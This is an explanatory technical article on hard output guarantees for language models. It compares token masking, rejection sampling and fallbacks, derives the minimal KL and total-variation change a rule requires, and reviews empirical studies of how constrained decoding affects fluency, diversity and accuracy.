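# Hard Guarantees on Language Model Outputs and What They Cost in Quality

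## What a hard guarantee is and what counts as lost quality

A hard guarantee means that a language model never produces output that breaks a stated rule. The rule may require every answer to be valid JSON, a text format programs use to exchange data, or it may forbid a certain word. Developers want such guarantees mostly because other software reads the output. One missing bracket can stop a program, so a model that gets the brackets right nearly every time will still stop it occasionally. Many researchers suspect that a guarantee makes text less fluent, less varied or less often correct. Whether it must do so depends on what the guarantee covers and what "quality" means.

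### From token probabilities to whole texts

A language model generates text in chunks called tokens. In English, a token ranges from a single character to a whole word, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage*. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often a few hundred thousand. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampling program then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the program draws a special end token.

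Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole text. Suppose a prompt asks a toy model to finish the sentence "The soup was". The model puts 0.5 on "good", 0.3 on "bad" and 0.2 on "not". After "not" it puts 0.4 on "good" and 0.6 on "bad", and after either adjective the sentence ends. Four outputs are possible:

| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.50 |
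| bad | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| not good | 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.08 |
| not bad | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 |

Real models differ only in scale. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings, where a string y of n tokens has probability

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(end | y₁ … yₙ)

and the vertical bar means "given". There is a technical catch. Next-token probabilities can each be in order and still fail to add up to one over finite texts. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a model that can never stop once it has produced a certain symbol, so that part of its probability drains away into endless text. In practice a length limit cuts such outputs off, and a cut-off output may well break the rule.

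The base model is the model before anyone imposes a guarantee, and it may already be tuned. Most models in use have gone through alignment tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) finds that this tuning narrows the range of likely outputs, so a guarantee usually acts on an already narrowed distribution.

### Zero probability, not low probability

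Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, put the definition in one line. Let b(y) equal 1 if the output y satisfies the rule, and 0 if it does not. A model p then gives a hard guarantee if, for every output y,

p(y) > 0 ⇒ b(y) = 1.

A hard guarantee means that every output the model can produce is valid. A simple example of a rule is a ban on the single word "bad", which the toy model above breaks with probability 0.42. Testing alone cannot establish a hard guarantee, because a model that has produced a million valid outputs may still have a small probability of producing an invalid one. The guarantee has to rest on an argument about how the outputs are generated.

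Asking for compliance in the prompt does not guarantee it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) used 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer ("The capital of France is ___") and told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, not to use that word. Over 40,000 samples, the forbidden word appeared 5% of the time when the model had been unlikely to produce it without the instruction, and 44% of the time when it had been the strong favourite. In 27% of the failures, the instruction had raised the word's probability. Other models do better. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had two models play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using five listed ones, with 194 Italian cards. With the ban in the prompt, 72.2% of the descriptions from gpt-oss-20b complied. When the model could reason before answering, 97.4% did,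 and the other 2.6% still broke the ban.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, has the same limit for a more basic reason. One could sample many texts from the model, delete those that contain the word "bad" and train on the rest. The new model would use the word less often. But a language model converts its internal scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that exponentiates them, and an exponential is never exactly zero. Any text that was possible before therefore stays possible, as Kim and colleagues point out. In the best reported result, from *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), supervised fine-tuning reached 99.87% compliance, which would leave about 1,300 violations in a million outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) observes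 that training aimed at making bad outputs rarer also typically lowers average performance somewhat, so a loss of quality under a hard guarantee is not necessarily due to the guarantee being hard.

A statistical guarantee allows some violations of the rule but puts a proven upper limit on how often they occur. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, sets a "risk budget" and uses samples to test whether the violation rate stays within it. *IntroConformal* (2026) guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that at least 83% of the claims it lets through are factual in expectation.

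A hard guarantee also covers only the rule as the checker applies it. The checker is the program that decides whether an output, or the beginning of one, is allowed. Even a ban on the word "bad" is awkward to apply, because words and tokens don't match one to one. OpenAI warns users of its token-biasing setting that a suppressed word can come back with different capitals or as a sequence of other tokens, and that suppressing part of a word can affect other words. Catching every variant means banning more than the word itself. One of the Taboo cards forbade the Italian exclamation *per la miseria*, which contains the words *per* ("for") and *la* ("the"). As a result, one of the two masking methods that Candussio and colleagues tried banned 2,171 tokens for that card, including common prepositions.

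Commercial guarantees have further gaps. In *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), Anthropic announced that its Claude models' responses would "always match" the developer's schema, which describes the fields the JSON must contain. In its documentation, *Structured outputs*, the company guarantees this "in most cases" and lists exceptions: the model may refuse, the text may hit the length limit, and values from a fixed list may be capitalized incorrectly. Under the strict definition, each exception is an invalid output with non-zero probability, so the guarantee is conditional. Valid JSON can also contain a wrong number, as OpenAI warned in its announcement of a similar feature, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024).

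### Ways of imposing a guarantee

In token masking, the checker determines at each step of generation which tokens could still lead to a valid output, given the text so far. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws the next token. In OpenAI's example, an opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object but not once the model has begun writing a field name. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of about 10,000 real schemas, describes token masking as the dominant technique in industry. OpenAI reported that training alone brought its model to 93% on a test of complicated schemas and that adding masking raised the score to 100%.

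Rejection sampling doesn't change how the model generates text. The program draws a complete output, runs the checker on it, and if it is invalid, discards it and draws again. With "bad" forbidden, the program would discard 42% of the toy model's draws on average. Rules that are harder to satisfy can waste an enormous number of draws, because they lower the acceptance rate, which is the probability that an unconstrained output is valid. Masking and rejection sampling both exclude the word, but they generally produce different distributions over the remaining texts.

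The crudest method is a fixed fallback, in which the program returns a prepared text, such as an apology or a refusal, whenever the checker rejects an output. This turns any checker into a hard guarantee with almost no computation, as long as the prepared text satisfies the rule. A refusal in ordinary prose does not satisfy a JSON rule, so OpenAI reports refusals in a separate field. The drawback of a fallback is that users get this text instead of an answer.

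The validity of a method's output can depend on different things than its quality does. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) describes a procedure that weights each candidate token by an estimate of how likely the text is to end up valid. Inaccurate estimates can lower the quality of the text, but the proof that every returned text is valid does not depend on their accuracy, because the estimate becomes an exact yes or no at the last token.

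### Four senses of quality

A guarantee alone is trivial to get. A model that prints "The soup was good" for every prompt satisfies the definition because it never uses the word "bad", but it is useless. Kim and colleagues make the same observation about any model that generates a single valid sequence. It is harder to meet the guarantee while preserving quality, a term people use to mean at least four different things.

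Fluency is how natural the text reads. The usual automatic measure is perplexity, which measures how poorly a scoring model predicts the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity counts as better, but dull text also scores well, so *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines perplexity with a count of distinct word sequences so that text can't score well just by repeating stock phrases.

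Diversity is the variety among many outputs, so a single output has none. Kim and colleagues measured it in an experiment where every 30-token text had to contain the string "amazing". When they filtered ordinary outputs of the base model, the overlap in five-token sequences between samples was 0.032. When they also asked for the word in the prompt before filtering, the overlap rose to 0.156. Every text in both sets obeyed the rule, so the loss of variety came from the prompt and not from the guarantee. How much such a loss matters depends on the use. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) separates precision, the share of outputs that are plausible, from recall, the share of plausible texts that the model covers, and argues that code generation needs precision and creative writing needs recall. However, diversity can also matter when the goal is accuracy. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics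 for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) found that low diversity in synthetic mathematics problems was associated with lower accuracy in the models trained on them.

Task accuracy is whether the output achieves its purpose, for example whether the program runs, the sum is right, or the other player guesses the Taboo word. Measuring it requires a standard outside the text, and it can rise or fall independently of how well the text reads.

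Closeness to the base model is the most abstract of the four. It refers to how little the probabilities have changed, and the standard measure is the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one distribution lies from another. Its advantage is that it can be measured without deciding what good text is. If a model rates "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" as 100 times more likely than the same sentence about Africa, and both sentences are valid, then Kim and colleagues want the ratio to stay at 100 after the guarantee is applied. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) sets the same target of producing only valid outputs, in their original proportions. Closeness preserves the base model's mistakes as well as its strengths.

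Computing time is best treated separately from all four, because a slow method may return exactly the text one wanted. Still, there is a trade-off between computing time and quality. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) say that existing ways of rejecting undesired outputs either take excessive computation or badly distort the distribution. But a guarantee does not always slow generation. On a set of function-call schemas, *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* reports a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30.3 with the masking library Outlines, and 6.4 with Guidance, another masking library, which skips some of the generation steps.

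### The argument that a guarantee must cost quality

The general case for a cost needs only three premises:

1. A hard guarantee gives probability zero to some outputs that the base model could have produced.
2. Removing those outputs changes the distribution.
3. A changed distribution is a worse one.

The premises about removal and change seem sound. A softmax gives every text some probability, so a rule that forbids any text removes some of it. Since probabilities sum to one, whatever "bad" and "not bad" lose must go to other outputs. The step from "changed" to "worse" is doubtful. If quality means closeness to the base model, the step is true by definition, and the conclusion amounts to little more than that a changed model has changed. If quality means fluency, diversity or accuracy, the step is an empirical claim.

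Some evidence supports this view. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that constraints sometimes make generated programs less likely to work, and attributes this to the constraints altering what the model learned from real code. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) studies models that refine a whole text at once instead of writing from left to right. The perplexity of one such model, LLaDA, rose from 23.9 to 222.8 under a constraint method called DINGO, and much of the output was incoherent. A rival method in the same tests did not degrade its own base model's output in this way, but it satisfied the rule only 92.9% of the time, so it does not provide a hard guarantee. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* goes further and describes a "fundamental tension", because the methods with stronger control had higher perplexity.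 That conclusion seems premature, because the stricter rule in that experiment required two descriptive words in a sentence of 8 to 15 words, and such a sentence is less predictable whoever writes it.

Constrained generation sometimes gives better results. Human players guessed the Taboo word from 38% of the descriptions written under constrained generation, compared with 23% of those written when the prompt stated the ban instead. There were only eight players, and constrained models sometimes revealed the answer, which may explain part of the gap. In *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models*, masking improved accuracy on downstream tasks by up to 4%.

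The toy model shows how both can happen. Forbidding "bad" through rejection sampling raises the probability of "good" from 0.50 to 0.86, and "not good" takes the remaining 0.14. The chance of a true answer rises from 0.62 to 0.86 if the soup was good, and falls from 0.38 to 0.14 if it was not.

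## The smallest change a guarantee requires

The toy model breaks the ban on "bad" with probability 0.42, so its acceptance rate, Z, is 0.58. Given a measure of the distance between two distributions, Z alone determines the smallest change to the model that a guarantee requires.

### Measuring the distance

The KL divergence compares two distributions p and q output by output. For each output it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and it averages these logarithms over outputs drawn from p:

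KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum runs over every output that p can produce. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one bit is 0.69 nats. In the toy model, rejection sampling raises the probability of "good" from 0.50 to 0.862 and that of "not good" from 0.08 to 0.138. Both texts become 1.72 times as likely, so every logarithm in the average is ln 1.72, and the new distribution is 0.545 nats from the base model.

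The order of the two distributions matters. KL(base, p) is infinite here because the base model still produces "bad" and p gives it probability zero. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) points out that this happens whenever a model can produce outputs that the target excludes. The usable direction for a hard guarantee is therefore KL(p, base), but it penalizes omissions only lightly. As *ARMOR* (2026) explains, a model can collapse onto a narrow set of outputs with little penalty, provided the reference model also produces them.

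Total variation distance is simpler. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ | p(y) − q(y) |

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outputs. It ranges from 0 to 1. In the toy model, the two permitted texts together gain 0.42 in probability and the two forbidden ones lose the same amount, so the distance is 0.42.

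### The closest valid distribution

The conditioned distribution, g, keeps the base model's valid outputs and divides their probabilities by Z so that they sum to one. For every valid output, then, base(y) = Z × g(y). Now let p be any distribution that produces only valid outputs, and substitute:

KL(p, base) = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / (Z × g(y)) ) = −ln Z + KL(p, g)

The term −ln Z comes out of the sum because it is the same for every output, and no choice of method can reduce it because it does not depend on p. The other term is never negative and is zero only when p equals g. The conditioned distribution g is therefore the closest valid distribution to the base model, and its distance is exactly −ln Z. Kim and colleagues prove this for any yes-or-no rule. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prove it prompt by prompt in *THINKSAFE*, a paper on retraining reasoning models to refuse harmful requests.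 Rejection sampling from the base model produces exactly this distribution, so it achieves the minimum if one can draw enough samples.

The formula separates the change the rule requires from any further change the method adds. A program that always prints "The soup was good" also satisfies the ban, and it is ln(1/0.5) = 0.693 nats from the base model. The ban requires 0.545 of that. The remaining 0.148 comes from never printing "The soup was not good", which the ban allows.

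Total variation distance also has a minimum, 1 − Z, because the base model gives the invalid outputs a combined probability of 1 − Z and a guaranteed model gives them zero. The conditioned distribution attains this minimum, but so do others. For example, moving the whole 0.42 to "good" and leaving "not good" at 0.08 also gives a total variation distance of 0.42. The KL divergence rises slightly, to 0.561 nats, because the odds between the two permitted texts change.

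| Acceptance rate Z | Valid outputs become more likely by a factor of | KL divergence, nats | KL divergence, bits | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 5.30 | 7.64 | 0.995 |
| 0.0023 | 435 | 6.07 | 8.76 | 0.9977 |

The two lowest rates come from experiments by Kim and colleagues. In one, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, used the required word "amazing" about once in 435 draws. In the other, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories was given a gloomy opening and wrote a highly positive last sentence about once in 200 draws. Enforcing either rule pushes total variation close to its maximum because the permitted texts were rare to begin with. Total variation does not measure whether those texts are any good.

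Surprisingly little of the distance comes from the guarantee being hard. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied the training of mathematical reasoning models and derived a lower limit on the change needed to make a rare success common. If a success turns up once in N draws and the aim is to see it with probability η, the KL divergence must be at least about

η × ln N − H(η), where H(η) = −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η)

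For the word "amazing", with N = 435, the smallest change is 5.14 nats for 90% compliance, 5.96 for 99% and 6.07 for full compliance. Going from 99% to full compliance adds about 0.12 nats. A developer who already needs the rule to hold nearly always can therefore make it always hold with little further change, at least if the method reaches the minimum.

Z also varies from prompt to prompt, and an overall acceptance rate can hide this. Suppose Z is 1 for half of all prompts and 0.01 for the other half. The overall rate is 0.505, which corresponds to a divergence of 0.68 nats. The true average is 2.30 nats, because the divergence is 4.61 nats for prompts with Z = 0.01 and zero for the rest.

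### When average quality falls, and when it rises

One can test directly whether a changed distribution is a worse one. Give each output a quality score q(y), and let b(y) again be 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. The average quality of the conditioned distribution is the base model's average of q × b, divided by Z. The covariance of q and b, which measures whether valid outputs tend to be the better ones, is the average of q × b minus Z times the average of q. Dividing by Z gives

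average quality after − average quality before = Cov(q, b) / Z

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, prove an identity of this form for online advertising, where filters remove some candidate ads before an auction. Evolutionary biologists know a more general form, the Price equation, in which the change in a trait's average under selection equals the covariance of the trait with fitness, divided by mean fitness (*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, 2012). Here, validity corresponds to fitness, and Z to mean fitness.

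Because b is only ever 0 or 1, the right-hand side simplifies to

(1 − Z) × (average quality of valid outputs − average quality of invalid outputs)

So conditioning lowers average quality only if the invalid outputs were on average better than the valid ones. Suppose the base model produces a valid output with probability Z = 0.8, and valid outputs have an average quality of 0.7. If the invalid outputs average 0.3, the base model's overall average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the guarantee raises it to 0.70. If the invalid outputs average 0.9, the overall average is 0.74, and the guarantee lowers it to 0.70. The same formula explains the soup example. When the soup was good, true statements make up 86% of the permitted probability and only 29% of the forbidden probability, so the ban helps. When the soup was bad, the shares are 14% and 71%, so the ban hurts.

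It can be hard to guess in advance whether a filter will raise or lower an average, because a filter and its reverse can move it in the same direction. Somani and colleagues simulated filters on click data from a video app, keeping a tenth of the items. The share of clicks rose relative to the forecast both when the filter favoured the items a second model ranked highest and when it favoured those ranked lowest. The shifts were small, between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points.

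The size of the change is easier to bound. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the difference between two averages is at most 1, so the change is at most 1 − Z in either direction. Enforcing a rule that the base model already satisfies 99% of the time can therefore change its accuracy by at most one percentage point. At Z = 0.0023 the bound is 99.8 points, which is too loose to be useful.

This limit applies only to the conditioned distribution. Lee and colleagues show that using a model p that approximates it can shift the score by up to a further √(δ/2), where δ is KL(g, p) in nats. With Z = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, the rule accounts for at most one percentage point and the approximation for up to ten. If a measured loss is larger than 1 − Z, part of it must therefore come from something other than the rule, such as the decoding method or a changed prompt.

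Variety needs separate treatment because it is a property of the whole distribution, not an average over single outputs. One simple measure is the chance that two draws are identical. In the toy model, the ban raises this chance from 36% to 76%, so variety falls. Conditioning can also increase variety. If a model gives one invalid output a probability of 0.9 and ten valid outputs 0.01 each, conditioning lowers the chance of a repeat from 81% to 10%.

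Kruszewski and colleagues counted a mathematical proof as valid if it was accepted by Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. Validity then means correctness, so conditioning would raise accuracy by the full 1 − Z on any problem the model can sometimes solve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter proof-writing model to approximate the conditioned distribution and tested it on 200 problems. With the setting that kept the most variety, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 55.3% to 62.0%. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 86.5% to 88.5%, which is only four more problems. The trained model still produced some wrong proofs, so the method did not provide a hard guarantee.

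GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scored higher on single attempts in the same test (70.0%) but lower over 256 attempts (81.0%). For one problem, it produced 16 identical answers. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the training objective for this loss of variety. Their explanation seems right about the target, since the conditioned distribution keeps every correct proof the base model could write, in the original proportions.

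### Prompts with no valid answer

All of these formulas divide by Z or take its logarithm, so they fail when Z is zero. Kim and colleagues assume that at least one valid output is possible, and Lee and colleagues make a similar assumption for every prompt. Softmax gives every text a nonzero probability, so Z is zero only if no text within the length limit satisfies the rule. A careless schema can cause this, for example by requiring a number that is both above 10 and below 5.

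Sampling cannot establish that a prompt is of this kind. At the acceptance rate of the "amazing" experiment, 1,000 draws would all fail about one time in ten. A program that uses rejection sampling therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback or refusal to return when it reaches that limit.

KL divergence is a poor guide to how much a fallback reduces quality. If the program reports failure through a separate status field, it returns something the base model could never have written, which makes the divergence infinite even if it happens only once in a million requests. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes the general problem that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while one has an infinite KL divergence from the other.

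Average quality is more informative. In the earlier case, an output is valid with probability Z = 0.8, and quality averages 0.7 for valid outputs and 0.3 for invalid ones, so the unconstrained model averages 0.62. If the program draws once and sends an apology worth 0 whenever the checker rejects the draw, the average falls to 0.56, whereas redrawing would raise it to 0.70. If invalid outputs crash the receiving software and are also worth 0, the unconstrained average is 0.56 too, so the apology doesn't lower it. When a prompt has no valid output, redrawing can't help, and the only choice is which fallback to send.

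In a more awkward case, valid outputs exist but all of them are wrong. Suppose a form requires a person's date of death and the person is alive. Every valid output contains a false date, so guaranteeing the format rules out every true answer. Making the field optional solves the problem, because the model can then omit the date.

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, work through a medical example. A system estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care, and a cautious policy caps the probability it may state. If the true probability is above the cap, the best permitted answer is the cap itself. For instance, if the true probability is 0.9 and the cap is 0.6, the KL divergence from the ideal prediction to the best permitted one is 0.23 nats. More data or a more capable model cannot reduce this divergence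 while the cap stays in place.

### When the base model is itself poor

Staying close to the base model looks like the wrong standard if the base model is bad at the task, because that preserves its mistakes too. Some training results support this worry. When *ARMOR* continued training a mathematics model from its best point so far, a penalty for moving away from the original base model led to "rapid performance deterioration". Kruszewski and colleagues note that some researchers drop the penalty altogether. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states that KL regularization, which penalizes distance from a reference model, "creates a finite target, not a correct one".

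According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), staying close to the original model is still useful because it keeps the new model writing the kind of text known to be reasonable. Without that restraint, a model trained for a high score can end up giving only a few answers that exploit errors in the scoring.

The derivation works for any starting distribution. "Base model" means whatever model one would use without the guarantee, so a developer with a better model should start from that one. *ARMOR* did this, using the best model so far as its reference. The guarantee also doesn't conflict with improving the model. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* gives the standard formula for improving a model with a score while keeping it close to a reference, which multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of its score and then rescales. Conditioning multiplies by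 b(y) and rescales, so the two steps give the same distribution in either order. The quality of the result depends on the reference and the score.

This reply is weakest when Z is small. A model can be good overall but poor in the rare cases where it satisfies the rule, and conditioning keeps only those cases. Rao and colleagues asked human experts to recheck mathematical answers that an automatic checker had passed. When a problem needed two attempts to yield both a passing and a failing answer, the experts judged 28% of the passing answers to be wrong, compared with 35% for three to four attempts and 49% for five to eight. These figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, because the problems that took more attempts were presumably also harder and the checker's errors explain much of the pattern, but they are a reason for caution about the few outputs that satisfy a demanding rule.

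Mguni and colleagues instead measure from the distribution the user would ideally want. The identity still applies, with the ideal distribution in the base model's place. If the ideal distribution contains only valid outputs, its acceptance rate is 1 and the rule requires no change to it, however large −ln Z is for the model in use. A better model would then remove the loss. If the ideal distribution would break the rule 10% of the time, every system with a hard guarantee is at least −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats away from it, and only changing the rule can lower that minimum.

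## Why blocking invalid tokens changes more than it must

Rejection sampling from the base model produces the conditioned distribution, which is the valid distribution closest to the base model's. Token masking, the more common technique, usually produces a different one. In the toy model, masking removes "bad" from the first step and rescales "good" and "not" to 0.714 and 0.286. After "not", only "good" remains, so "The soup was not good" has a probability of 0.286 under masking and 0.138 under conditioning. Both methods use the same model and the same ban, so the difference comes entirely from the decoding method.

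### How token masking works

Masking needs a checker that works on unfinished text. For formats such as JSON, the checker usually uses a grammar, a set of formal rules that defines the valid strings. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) describes the loop that most implementations share. After each token, the checker updates the text's position in the grammar and works out which tokens to allow next. The program blocks the others and divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their sum, A, so an allowed token with probability p gets p/A. The method works with any way of choosing the next token, according to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), but it needs the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

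The checker's record has two parts. The parser state tracks the symbols the model has completed, and the lexer state tracks progress within an unfinished symbol. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with "(bvand s t)", an expression in a language for manipulating strings of bits. Suppose the model has produced "(", "b" and "v" as three tokens. The parser state shows only an opening bracket. The lexer state shows that the unfinished symbol can only become "bvand", "bvlshr" or "bvor", so the checker allows the token "a" and blocks "x".

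Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that any text finished in this way is valid, because every allowed token leaves at least one valid ending possible and the checker allows the end token only when the text is already valid. The proof doesn't cover texts that never finish. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a model writing JSON could keep opening braces until it reaches the length limit. Their method also blocks any token that leaves no valid ending within the remaining length. To their knowledge, the widely used masking systems don't do this.

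### The five-bit example

The checker determines only whether a text can still end validly, not how likely the model is to end it that way. Özgü and colleagues show the effect with a model that writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so all 32 strings are equally likely. The rule allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Z is therefore 17/32, and the conditioned distribution gives each valid string probability 1/17.

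Under masking, the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, because both can still lead to a valid string. After a 1, the checker allows everything, and each of the 16 possible strings keeps its original probability of 1/32. After a 0, the only valid string is 00000, so the checker blocks 1 at each of the four remaining steps, and rescaling raises the probability of 0 from 1/2 to 1. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2, 8.5 times its probability under conditioning.

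| Output | Base model | Masking | Conditioned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 15 other strings starting with 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The KL divergence of masking from the base model has two terms, one for 00000 and one for the strings starting with 1:

KL(masking, base) = ½ × ln 16 + ½ × ln 1 = 1.386 nats

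Any method that guarantees this rule must change the model's distribution by at least −ln(17/32) ≈ 0.633 nats. Masking changes it by about 0.754 nats more, which is masking's divergence from the conditioned distribution, so more than half of the total change is avoidable.

Masking's total variation distance from the base model is 15/32, exactly the minimum of 1 − Z, so this measure doesn't detect the problem. Masking always achieves the minimum as long as the checker blocks only tokens that rule out every valid ending and no length limit cuts the text off. Dividing by A never lowers a probability, so only invalid outputs become less likely. The limit of 1 − Z on the change in average quality therefore applies to exact masking too.

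Masking redistributes the probability of invalid outputs incorrectly. Conditioning shares it among all valid outputs in proportion to their original probabilities, whereas masking gives it to valid outputs that begin the same way as the invalid ones, however unlikely they were. Melcer and colleagues describe a model that starts half its texts with A, under a rule that forbids a second A. Masking gives the text AB a probability of one half even if the model follows A with B only once in 10,000 times.

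### The exact correction

Let h(x) be the probability that the base model, continuing freely from the text x, ends with a valid output. For an empty text, h is the acceptance rate Z. The conditioned distribution chooses the next token v with probability

g(v | x) = p(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x)

where xv is the text with v added. In other words, one multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the model will finish validly after it, and then rescales. Over a whole output, each h in a numerator cancels the same h in the next denominator. Only the last one, which is 1 for a valid output, and the first one, Z, remain. The product is p(y)/Z, the conditioned distribution.

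In the five-bit example, h is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Multiplying by the model's probabilities gives 1/32 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. No later step needs correcting. Masking is equivalent to setting h to 1 for every allowed token.

This correction has several names. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* credits Park and colleagues, who called h "expected future grammaticality". *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls h future validity, and probability theorists call the reweighting a Doob h-transform. Computing h exactly is intractable for grammars in general, so practical methods estimate it, which takes extra computing time.

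Nie and colleagues also work through a case that resembles a spending limit. A model writes 30 bits, each of them 1 with probability 0.7, and the rule allows at most 15 ones. Masking changes nothing until the model has written its fifteenth 1, and then it forces zeros to the end. The correction lowers the probability of a 1 to 0.482 at the first bit. The total variation distance between the two resulting distributions is 0.909.

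### Tokens that don't match the grammar's symbols

A different distortion arises when the checker blocks valid tokens. Grammars describe text in symbols such as a quotation mark or a number, while a model's tokens often cover parts of several symbols. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a model has just opened a JSON object and started a new line, and its most likely next token combines spaces with a quotation mark. This is valid JSON, but a naive checker that tests one symbol at a time blocks it because it spans two symbols. The model then has to choose a token it would rarely have chosen otherwise, such as a tab, and continue from that unusual beginning.

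Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured the effect by having Mistral 7B, a small open model, answer school mathematics problems in JSON. Accuracy was 41.5% without constraints and 30.8% with the naive checker. The unconstrained model already produced well-formed JSON 95.2% of the time, so exact masking could have lowered accuracy by at most 4.8 points. The naive checker lowered it by 10.7, so at least half of the loss came from blocking valid tokens. With a checker that recognized every token spanning several symbols, accuracy was 41.8%, a difference of about one answer in 400 from the unconstrained model. With a checker that recognized only some of these tokens, accuracy fell to 10%, apparently because the checker pushed the model into irregular spacing.

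Templates can cause the same problem. Some programs save time by inserting the fixed parts of a JSON object themselves, but they split the text into tokens the model would not have chosen. Accuracy was 34.5% with such a template, and allowing flexible spacing raised it to 40.3%.

Matching tokens to symbols correctly does not solve the problem of future validity. In the five-bit example, the checker never blocks a token that could lead to a valid string, but the distortion remains.

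### What the distortion does in practice

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A code model has to name the function that computes a matrix's rank in PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. Its first choice, with a probability of 57.44%, is "matrix_rank", which this version no longer has. The correct function, "linalg.matrix_rank", is second at 19.21%. The unrelated function "matrix_power" has only 0.20%.

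Masking raises the probability of "matrix_power" to 57.70%. The checker allows "matrix" as the first token because some existing functions begin that way. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the checker blocks it, and rescaling raises the remaining 0.41% to 100%. If the first token's probability had accounted for the invalid name, the answer would have begun with "matrix" only 0.55% of the time.

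When AdapTrack, the method in the paper, finds a blocked continuation, it may go back and choose a different earlier token. The larger the share of probability the checker has blocked, the more likely AdapTrack is to go back. Li and colleagues tested it on 419 functions from an old version of TensorFlow, which is another such library, and on real code from GitHub that used these functions. They also tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two general programming benchmarks, with a checker for type errors. The table gives the share of correct first attempts by Qwen2.5 Coder 7B.

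| Test | Unconstrained | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old functions under the new version's names | 7.16% | 18.38% | 54.89% |
| Real code from GitHub | 21.70% | 35.60% | 49.30% |
| HumanEval | 65.41% | 64.15% | 69.18% |
| MBPP | 66.92% | 66.67% | 70.77% |

The first test exaggerates the damage masking usually does, because Li and colleagues designed it so that the name the model rated most probable would often be invalid. Even there, masking was better than no constraint, though it improved results less than AdapTrack did. On the general benchmarks, the gap between masking and AdapTrack shrinks to four or five points. Two of the other three models that Li and colleagues tested did best on MBPP with no constraint, which they attribute to the type checker rather than the decoding method.

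Melcer and colleagues tested their method, Approximately Aligned Decoding, on prose. The method also backtracks after an error, usually to a recent point where the model was uncertain, but it only approximates the conditioned distribution. They asked Mistral 7B for texts that avoid a given vowel, such as instructions for tying a tie without the letter "i". Human raters scored the quality of 25 texts per method from 1 to 5. The unconstrained texts averaged 4.68, but all the published examples used the banned vowel. Approximately Aligned Decoding averaged 4.52 and masking averaged 3.56.

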